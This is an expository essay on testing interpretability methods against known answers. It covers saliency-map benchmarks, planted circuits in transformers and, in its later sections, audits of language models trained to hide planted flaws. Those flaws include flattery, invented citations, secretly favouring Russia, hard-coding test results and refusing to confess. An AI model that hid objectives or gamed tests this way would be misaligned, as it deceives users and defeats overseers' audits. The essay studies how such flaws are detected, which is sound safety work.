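There are also 100,000 complex questions, for which the correct map is less certain. One question is about other objects that are the same size as a small brown sphere. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere. A wider one adds three other small objects, and the widest adds a large purple cylinder because one step in the question selects all shiny objects. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant objects can be defined in more than one way. The network may also take different steps from the program that generated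 the question.

The grey surface is the same in every picture, so it can't predict an answer. But if an object casts a shadow on it, the shadow may reveal the object's shape, and a mask of the object leaves that evidence in the background. The benchmark is also of little use for studying clutter, since its background is closer to plain grey than to a photograph.

Scores on CLEVR-XAI are the best case for each method, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the same benchmark. For SmoothGrad, they considered five noise levels, four options for the number of copies and four versions of the formula, which allows 80 combinations.

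### Birds with removable parts

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues took their birds from *FunnyBirds*, an earlier benchmark by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023). The original images are in colour and vary in lighting, viewpoint and background objects. Each species has one part of each type, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. That allows 2,592 species, of which Hesse and colleagues chose 50 at random.

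Removing the beak from a rendered bird leaves no hole or smudge. In the training images, a bird with missing parts is labeled with every species that has its remaining parts.

Hesse and colleagues also measure whether the network uses the background. They remove the background objects one at a time and count an object as unimportant if the score for the bird's species drops by less than 5%. The share of unimportant objects is the network's background independence, which they report separately from accuracy.

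This is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it can miss effects. An object whose removal raises the score counts as unimportant, even though it influenced the network. Several objects that each contribute 4% would also count as unimportant, although removing all of them might lower the score considerably.

In tests of 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with different kinds of network. The order of the methods changed from one network to another. All the methods ranked the parts poorly by importance, even when they found the important areas.

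Hesse and colleagues also tried real photographs as backgrounds, along with textured bird parts. They report that their results were "largely unaffected" because the networks learned to ignore the distractions, and they kept the simpler images. This seems to conflict with the sharp drop on baseball stadiums, but the two benchmarks score maps differently. To measure how well a map ranks the parts, Hesse and colleagues compute

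correctness = (1 + ρ)/2

where ρ is the rank correlation between the attribution on each part and the drop in score when that part disappears. If half the attribution moves from the bird to a forest behind it, and each part loses the same proportion, the order of the parts stays the same and so does correctness. PAFL would fall by half.

Another of their measures does penalise maps that mark unimportant background objects. But a part or object counts as marked only if its share of the attribution exceeds a threshold, which they can adjust for each method. Faint attribution spread across the background may therefore have little effect on this measure too.

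### Real photographs with a planted feature

A network trained on photographs of birds may not use a watermark even if it predicts the species perfectly, because the birds' appearance predicts the species too. Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by making the birds uninformative. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so with r = 0.5 the new label is unrelated to the bird. They then alter only the images with one of the two new labels, for example by adding a watermark.

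A network that does not use the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, the chance that such a network classifies at least 95% correctly is below 10⁻⁴³. High accuracy therefore shows that the network uses the planted feature.

Besides the watermark, Zhou and colleagues tried a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours and a stripe with random noise. The correct region includes every pixel that an alteration could change in either class, since a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence. For example, if one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network could base both answers on the top edge alone.

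They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five saliency methods consistently put nearly all its attribution in the correct region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. An even map would have scored 40%.

The maps showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. As the networks learned to rely on the planted features during training, the attribution on those features did not rise consistently in most cases. The main exception was SHAP applied to watermarks, but it also gave larger watermarks more attribution than smaller ones. This preference for larger watermarks is a drawback because people most need help with features they would otherwise overlook.

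Zhou and colleagues write that the rest of the photograph can't contribute to the high accuracy, but the labels ensure only that it can't contribute on its own. A network could detect a darkened centre by comparing it with the edge, using the edge as a suppressor, and a faithful map could then mark the edge. A pure black and white watermark needs less comparison with its surroundings, so of the five alterations, it gives the region that is safest to treat as correct.

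The correct map becomes less certain when the bird still helps to predict the label. Zhou and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the network's accuracy between the planted feature and the rest. Suppose r = 0.8 and the network is always right. By their calculation, accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the planted feature and at most 0.8 with the rest of the photograph. The minimum value of the planted feature and the maximum value of the rest are then

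planted feature: ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

rest of the photograph: ½[(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

so the planted feature should get at least 70% of the attribution. But at r = 1 the same calculation still gives it at least 50%, although the network could then ignore it and recognise the bird. The calculation is therefore convincing only when r is close to 0.5.

The earlier test with birds on sky and dogs on bamboo did not change the labels in this way. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those images and found that it was accurate when shown the animals alone, the backgrounds alone or both. We therefore can't assume that a correct map for that network would leave out the animals.

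### Shapes on crowded drawings

Domeniconi and colleagues, in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, return to simple shapes but place them on scenes from *Where's Waldo?*. Their six classes are circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty. The shapes have random colours, angles, sizes and positions. Some are very small, which makes the test hard for methods that produce coarse maps.

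All six classes use the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test images use different scenes from the training images.

Domeniconi and colleagues trained three convolutional networks (ResNet18, VGG11 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and one transformer (Swin-Tiny). A transformer compares patches of the image with one another. They applied ten saliency methods to each network. Five are related to Grad-CAM: Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, ScoreCAM, ShapleyCAM and Guided Grad-CAM. The other five are LIME, KernelSHAP (an approximation of SHAP), DeepLIFT, Input times Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

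They ran the methods related to Grad-CAM on an early stage of each network instead of the usual last layer. This makes the maps finer but noisier, so the results don't show how these methods perform with their normal settings.

To compare a map L with the correct map G, they compute the cosine similarity

sim(L, G) = (L · G) / (‖L‖ ‖G‖)

which is 1 if the two maps are proportional. It treats faint attribution more leniently than PAFL does. For a TextBox image with only the large box, suppose every box pixel gets 1 and every background pixel gets 0.05. PAFL is 0.33, but cosine similarity is 0.95. If the same amount of background attribution falls on only 100 pixels, PAFL is still 0.33 and cosine similarity drops to 0.45. Their score therefore mainly penalises bright errors.

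### Does 99% accuracy show that the background is irrelevant?

All four networks were about 99% accurate on the test images. Domeniconi and colleagues infer that the networks classify by shape, not background, so a correct map marks only the shape.

The accuracy does show that the background rarely decides the answer. If a network followed the background in a fraction q of the images and was right in all the others, its accuracy would be

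(1 − q) + q/6 = 1 − 5q/6

because an answer based on the background is right one time in six. An accuracy of 99% means that q is only about 1.2%.

The background could still change the score, as with the stadium photographs. Suppose a network gives "circle" a score of 10 and every other class at most 2. If 2 of the 10 points come from round heads in the crowd, removing the heads lowers the score to 8 and the answer stays the same. A faithful map should give the heads a fifth of the attribution. Domeniconi and colleagues would count that attribution as "definitely an error", and no level of classifier accuracy can rule this case out.

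The correct map is also hard to define for the empty shapes, because a network can distinguish an empty circle from a filled one by looking at the background inside the ring. If the map contains only the coloured pixels, it leaves out the evidence that the circle is empty. If it includes the whole interior, it also includes pixels that the network may not need. Tjoa and Guan mark distinguishing features separately from the rest of an object for a similar reason, although they too use judgement to decide what belongs in each category.

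Swapping the scenes behind the shapes would test the inference directly. Until someone does this for the four networks, the benchmark's correct maps are a reasonable approximation. A large error is fairly strong evidence against a saliency method, but a small amount of attribution on the crowd may be correct.

### Scores that need no correct map

For ordinary photographs, many researchers use scores that require only the image, the map and the network. Average Drop multiplies each pixel by its value in the map, where 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and 0 turns it black. If p is the probability the network gives the class on the original image, and p′ is the probability on the masked image, then

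Average Drop = max(0, p − p′) / p

and a lower value is better. (The 2026 paper prints p′ in the denominator, which would allow values above 1.) If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6, Average Drop is 0.33.

A map that assigns a value of 1 to every pixel leaves the image unchanged, so p′ = p and Average Drop is 0. This is the best possible value, even though the map contains no information about the network.

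ADCC is designed to prevent this by combining Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average value of the map, so it is high for maps that mark everything. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map made from the masked image. ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − Average Drop. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its parts is, so the map of ones, which has a complexity of 1, scores close to zero.

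A map of 0.5 everywhere gets around this. It halves the brightness of the picture, which the network may still recognise. Domeniconi and colleagues set one pixel to 0 and another to 1, so that rescaling the map to the range from 0 to 1 leaves it unchanged. If the same map comes out every time, coherency is 1. With a complexity of 0.5 and an Average Drop of 0.1,

ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73

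for a map that depends on neither the picture nor the network. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this map had Average Drop and ADCC scores comparable to those of real saliency methods.

ROAD (Remove and Debias) uses the order of the pixels. It replaces the most important 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% with a noisy blend of their surroundings, then does the same starting from the least important pixels. The score is

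ROAD = average of (p after removing the least important − p after removing the most important)

Suppose p is 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 after removing the least important pixels, and 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 after removing the most important. The differences average 0.58. A constant map does not rank the pixels in a meaningful order, so both kinds of removal should have about the same effect and ROAD should be close to 0.

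ROAD depends only on the order of the attribution values, so it can't detect faint attribution spread over the background. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a map to the power 1/8, which turns 0.001 into 0.42 and makes faint attribution obvious, but the ROAD score stayed at 0.71.

They therefore propose ARCC, which replaces Average Drop in the combined score with ROAD:

ARCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD)

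In their example with the power of 1/8, ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. For the constant map of 0.5, a ROAD of 0.02 would give an ARCC of only 0.06.

ROAD's large steps cause a problem with small objects, and ARCC inherits this problem. In a 64 by 64 image, the first step removes 819 pixels. A map could rank 719 background pixels above all 100 pixels of the large box, and the first step would still remove the entire box. If the background doesn't affect the network, the map's ROAD score would be as high as a perfect map's, although its IOU would be 0.

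### Using known answers to rank the scores

Domeniconi and colleagues tested these scores directly on the Waldo images. They computed each score for the maps from their ten methods, then measured how well it correlated with the maps' similarity to the correct answers. They repeated this on the FunnyBirds images, using Hesse and colleagues' combined score as the standard.

ARCC had the highest correlation on the Waldo images. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD were about equal. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both, so a good Average Drop score is weak evidence of a saliency map's quality, even though many papers report it.

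ARCC's advantage over ROAD is less certain to hold on photographs. Its complexity term gives small maps higher scores, which helps when the correct region is a small shape. Suppose two maps mark exactly the right pixels, each with a coherency of 1 and a ROAD of 0.9. ARCC is 0.95 if the correct region covers 5% of the image, but 0.73 if it covers half. A faithful map would therefore score lower when the network uses a large area of background.

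The same bias toward small maps affects the evaluation of RefineCAM, a method from the same paper. RefineCAM multiplies the maps from an early layer and all the deeper layers, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every layer's map. With four layers, a pixel at 0.9 in each map falls to 0.66, and one at 0.3 falls to 0.008. This removes much of the haze, but it also tends to reduce complexity and so raise ARCC, whether or not the haze was faithful. Domeniconi and colleagues evaluated RefineCAM by its ARCC on photographs. It raised the score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on the transformer.

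The ranking of ordinary methods also depended on the network. DeepLIFT had the highest ARCC on VGG11, at 0.54, and the lowest of the ten original methods on the transformer, at 0.07. Testers should therefore choose the type of network used in practice, even if that means using a simpler set of images.

### Choosing a route

For each kind of test, the table lists the question the test is best used to answer and the check that would most strengthen its correct maps.

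| What the tester wants to know | Suitable images | What supports the correct map | Most useful extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the map change when the network's task changes? | Objects pasted into scenes | Two networks use different parts of the same images | Swap the scene and measure the change in score |
| Can the map pick out one of several objects? | Rendered scenes with simple questions | The question identifies a single object | Remove the other objects one at a time |
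| Does the map rank the parts of an object correctly? | Rendered birds with removable parts | Removing each part shows its effect on the score | Remove parts in pairs |
| Would the map reveal an artefact in real photographs? | Photographs with random labels and a planted watermark | High accuracy is practically impossible without the watermark | Change the rest of the photograph and keep the watermark |
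| Can the map find a small object in clutter? | Shapes on crowded drawings | The background doesn't predict the class | Put the same shape on several scenes |
| Which of several maps suits a network whose reasoning is unknown? | Ordinary photographs, scored with ROAD or ARCC | No correct map, only the network's response to altered images | Score constant maps and edge filters as well |

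## What a controlled test allows one to conclude about real use

People who rely on saliency maps work with photographs or scans that have no correct map, so a score on artificial images is useful to them only if it carries over to real ones. Kim and colleagues argue that poor scores carry over, though good ones may not. They chose black backgrounds to make the objects easy to find and expected this to help the saliency methods too, so they treat a SMERF score as roughly "an optimistic upper bound" on how well a method will do in more complicated real situations. In their conference slides, they say that a method that fails these tasks will not be as effective on real ones.

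To infer that a method which fails on plain images will also fail on photographs, one has to assume that plain images are easier for every method and that whatever makes a method fail on shapes also affects it on photographs. For the result to apply to real use, the networks in the test also have to resemble the ones people use.

### Is a plain image easier for every method?

SMERF's results support this, because scores generally fell when stadium photographs replaced the black background. But a plain image is only easy if it suits the method. Suppose we swap the colours in TextBox to put black objects on a white background. A network could presumably learn the large-box rule just as well, but Integrated Gradients with a black reference would have a PAFL of 0, because black pixels get no attribution. In a photograph of a brown dog, hardly any of the dog's pixels are completely black, so the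 same method might put most of its attribution on the dog. The PAFL of 0 shows a real problem with the reference input, but it isn't an upper bound on the score for the dog.

How plain a background looks to a person is also a poor guide to how well a saliency method will work on it. In *XAI-TRIS*, LRP seems to have done worse on the soft blotches of smoothed noise than on varied photographs, although the shapes were also weaker on the blotches.

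PAFL scores may not be comparable even when a map is equally good on both kinds of image, because faint background attribution lowers PAFL much more for small objects than for large ones. PAFL can therefore be low on small shapes and still be high on photographs with large objects. The upper-bound argument makes sense only if the objects are about the same size.

### Do the failures have the same causes?

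The argument is most convincing for errors caused by irrelevant objects. In SMERF, attribution moved to these objects as more of them appeared, even though the rule stayed the same. Photographs usually contain more objects than TextBox images. The watermark study found what looks like the same fault in photographs of cats and dogs, where the maps highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it.

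Some causes of low scores in a controlled test may disappear in real use. Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes it almost impossible to mark a 4 by 4 box precisely, but the coarseness matters much less when the object covers most of the grid. A low score on tiny shapes is therefore weak evidence against using Grad-CAM on close-up photographs.

Photographs also bring problems that TextBox doesn't have, such as lighting that affects both the object and the background. A method that passes the test on a black background may still fail on photographs because of these problems, but they can't explain a failure on TextBox.

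### Are the networks alike?

SMERF's main networks are small and were trained only on shapes, whereas many of the classifiers people want explained are large and were trained on photographs. Kim and colleagues partly address this difference by repeating their tests on AlexNet and VGG16, where they found the same trends. But these larger networks also learned the TextBox rules, so the experiment varies network design much more than what the networks learned.

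A method can also score higher on a different network, as the Gradient and SmoothGrad did on adversarially trained networks under the simple rules. The scores from the ordinary networks were therefore not an upper bound for these two methods. Clark and colleagues warn that users may not realise how much explanations can differ between networks that are about equally accurate.

The best approach is to repeat the controlled test on the type of network in use, starting from the same pretrained weights. Training on the test images will still change the network, but much less than training from scratch would.

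### Why a failure tells more than a pass

One well-checked failure, such as the one with the hand-set network in *AttributionLab*, refutes the claim that a method works for every classifier. Most practical claims are weaker, so we have to compare probabilities.

Suppose 30% of methods are reliable on photographs. A reliable method passes the easy test 95% of the time, and an unreliable one passes half the time. (These numbers are invented.) After a pass, the probability that the method is reliable is

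0.3 · 0.95 / (0.3 · 0.95 + 0.7 · 0.5) = 45%

After a failure, it is

0.3 · 0.05 / (0.3 · 0.05 + 0.7 · 0.5) = 4%

A pass raises the probability by half, while a failure nearly rules the method out.

A failure is close to decisive only if reliable methods rarely fail the easy test. If they pass only 70% of the time, the probability that a method is reliable is 38% after a pass and 20% after a failure. The strongest objections to controlled tests are reasons to think that reliable methods fail them more often than the tests' designers assume.

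### When the task causes the failure

Yona and Greenfeld raise an objection of this kind to Adebayo and colleagues' check with random weights. The Gradient method passed this check, but Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized.

A picture of a single handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights it, and the map for a random network may too, because even random filters can respond to the strokes. Similar maps from the two networks are therefore no evidence against the saliency method.

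Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding: the task determines both what the network learns and which images researchers use for the check. Their remedy is to average over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the saliency map of image x for a network trained on task t, M′ is the untrained network, and P(t | x) is the probability that the image comes from task t.

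They add a task in which half the digits are missing their bottom half and the network has to recognise which ones. If the two tasks are equally common, an intact digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3 and from the new one with probability 1/3. For Guided Backpropagation, the difference between the maps is close to zero on the ordinary task but obvious on the new one. The average difference is therefore not zero, so the method does respond to training.

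In another experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to identify the addition and another the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of the two determine the label. A network pretrained on photographs and retrained for this task reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, both the Gradient and Guided Backpropagation mark the object that determines the label.

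Yona and Greenfeld's objection is a serious problem for the original check but a smaller one for SMERF, where the same image has different correct maps under different rules. They see promise in tasks designed this way. Their evidence for the objection is also limited, since they tested only two methods and judged example maps by eye.

A failure in one controlled test does not show that a method fails in general. Guided Backpropagation looked accurate on Yona and Greenfeld's tasks but had a low PAFL in SMERF, even under the simple rules. Part of the difference may come from PAFL, which counts faint attribution that is easy to overlook in a picture. Yona and Greenfeld suggest asking which method is better for a given task instead of trying to rule methods out.

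### When the benchmark is too strict

Clark and colleagues concede that a benchmark like theirs might lead people to reject a method that is fit for its purpose, though they call this risk far-fetched. The risk seems realistic for an engineer who needs to see suppressors, because *XAI-TRIS* counts attribution on them as an error. Similarly, a low PAFL caused by faint haze shouldn't matter much to someone who only wants to find the most important region.

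Before running a test, researchers should decide which map counts as correct and which score to use, based on their purpose. Giving up controlled tests would probably leave weaker evidence. Clark and colleagues cite a survey in which one in three papers on explainable AI evaluated methods only with anecdotal evidence.

### Circuits planted in transformers

Researchers who study language models also lack known answers. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out the algorithm a network has learned, often by looking for a circuit, the parts of the network that carry out a particular task. Nobody knows the true circuits of a large language model, so some researchers build networks that contain a circuit they chose.

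*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates short programs directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program computes, at each position in a text, what share of the characters so far are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. One layer of the network marks each "x" with a 1, and the next averages these marks. The signal passed between layers has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer.

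Lindner and colleagues propose using these networks to test interpretability methods but don't report any such test. They acknowledge that the networks aren't necessarily realistic. Each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks often seem to represent many features in shared dimensions.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) try to make planted circuits more natural by training new networks to follow the compiled programs. During training, they run a network on two inputs and copy one component's activity from the second run into the first. The answer has to change exactly as it would in the program if the component belongs to the planned circuit, and stay the same otherwise. The collection contains 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on compiled programs.

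They tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) removes connections that have little effect on the output. In comparisons of randomly chosen results, it beat Subnetwork Probing about 74% of the time and Edge Attribution Patching 91%. It was statistically indistinguishable from a version of Edge Attribution Patching that uses integrated gradients. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found ACDC and Subnetwork Probing about equally good.

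The way Gupta and colleagues planted the circuits may have affected this ranking. They found that the derivatives in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to make no errors. That could disadvantage methods that depend on derivatives in a way that ordinary networks wouldn't.

To check how natural the networks are, Gupta and colleagues disabled the components that ACDC had rejected and measured the remaining accuracy at various cut-offs. The results correlated at 0.80 with those for ordinarily trained networks, while the results for Tracr networks correlated at only 0.57. ACDC also found the circuits more easily in most of the Tracr networks. In this case, the more artificial networks were easier, which must be true for the upper-bound argument to hold.

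However, the planted circuits may not be entirely correct. Replacing the activity of a component outside the circuit with zeros should not change the answer, but in one task it did so in at least 75% of trials for half of these components. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider this method unreliable, since it can push a network into states that never normally occur.

They argue that a method that can't find the circuits in these networks won't give faithful results for the most advanced language models. Kim and colleagues also make this argument, and the unusually small derivatives are a reason for the same caution.

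### Flaws planted in language models

Auditors of language models look for unwanted behaviour that a model doesn't reveal when asked. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. The paper's own benchmark uses 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests.

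They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training a model on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an examination succeeded if at least one of its ten guesses was right.

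| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and many answers whose opening words a helper model has supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat and many messages that the model writes in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

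Training mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training.

Tools that read or change internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. Someone who had tested the tools only on the easiest models would have recommended them for models on which they lower the success rate.

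Finding the right evidence didn't always lead to the right conclusion either. One behaviour under investigation was cheating on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool found internal features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, some participants in the dog-breed study recommended the faulty network despite its odd saliency maps.

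### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planted flaws can be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences (2025)* examines 33 models, each trained for one narrow purpose. Comparing a model's internal activity with the original model's was enough to reveal that purpose, even on unrelated text. The paper calls these signals "artificially strong" compared with those from realistic training and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, their models may be easier to audit than models with naturally acquired flaws.

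But planted flaws aren't easier for every tool to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a project that used up to seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in a small language model. They used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Its success correlated with the models' general knowledge (0.76) and the quality of their chat (0.61), so the quirk was easier to read in models that training had damaged less. With 19 models and three quirks, other differences between the training methods could explain part of this.

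The usual check measures how often the planted behaviour appears, so it doesn't reveal damage to a model's ordinary answers. Two of the models showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself.

Wang and colleagues also found that mixing in ordinary chat data could make models less natural, so they advise against doing it indiscriminately. They prefer to average the weights of the original model, W₀, with those of the model that has the flaw, W₁:

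W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

A smaller q makes the model more natural but the flaw weaker, much as lower opacity makes a TextBox object blend into its background. Testing a tool at several values of q would show how strong a flaw must be for the tool to find it.

These results mean that nobody can assume a planted case is easier than a real one. Developers have to show that it is easier for their own tool by comparing more and less natural versions of the same test.

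### What may rest on a pass

If a saliency method clearly fails on a network that follows a simple rule and has been shown to ignore everything else, that is a good reason to stop using the method on similar networks and tasks until someone finds the cause. Passing the test supports a much weaker conclusion, and the further check needed depends on what one wants to claim.

| Claim | What a controlled pass supports | Further check |
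|---|---|---|
| Developer: "This method shows what our network relies on." | It did so for the networks, objects and backgrounds in the test | Plant a feature in the photographs the network will handle, retrain the network on them, and vary how visible the feature is |
| Developer: "The network used this part of this photograph." | The marked part is worth investigating | Change only that part and measure the score |
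| Auditor: "The tool has found a flaw." | The finding is a lead | Compare the model's behaviour with and without the suspected trigger |
| Auditor: "The model has no hidden flaw." | Very little | Measure how often the tool misses different kinds of flaw and how often it accuses sound models |
| Regulator: "People with these maps will catch faulty classifiers." | The maps may contain the necessary information | Test whether people decide better with the maps than without them |
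| Regulator: "The classifier will work in new surroundings." | Nothing, because the test was of the saliency method | Measure the classifier's accuracy in those surroundings |

Wang and colleagues show how to check for a trigger. They trained models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, then compared the models' answers when the case description included a female patient and when it didn't. If changing only the patient's sex changes the diagnosis, the auditor has evidence of the bias without relying on any interpretability tool.

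The claim that a model has no hidden flaw is the hardest to support. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw, and a tool finds 58% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing in a model, the probability that the model has a flaw falls from 10% to 4.5%. If the tool finds only 22% of flaws, because the developers trained the model in a way that hides them better, the same result lowers the probability only to 8%.

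Even this calculation requires knowing how often the investigator would report a flaw in a sound model. *AuditBench* doesn't provide that rate, because all 56 models had a planted flaw and the investigator had to submit guesses every time. An auditor who wants to certify models needs a test that includes some models without a planted flaw and an investigator that can report finding nothing.
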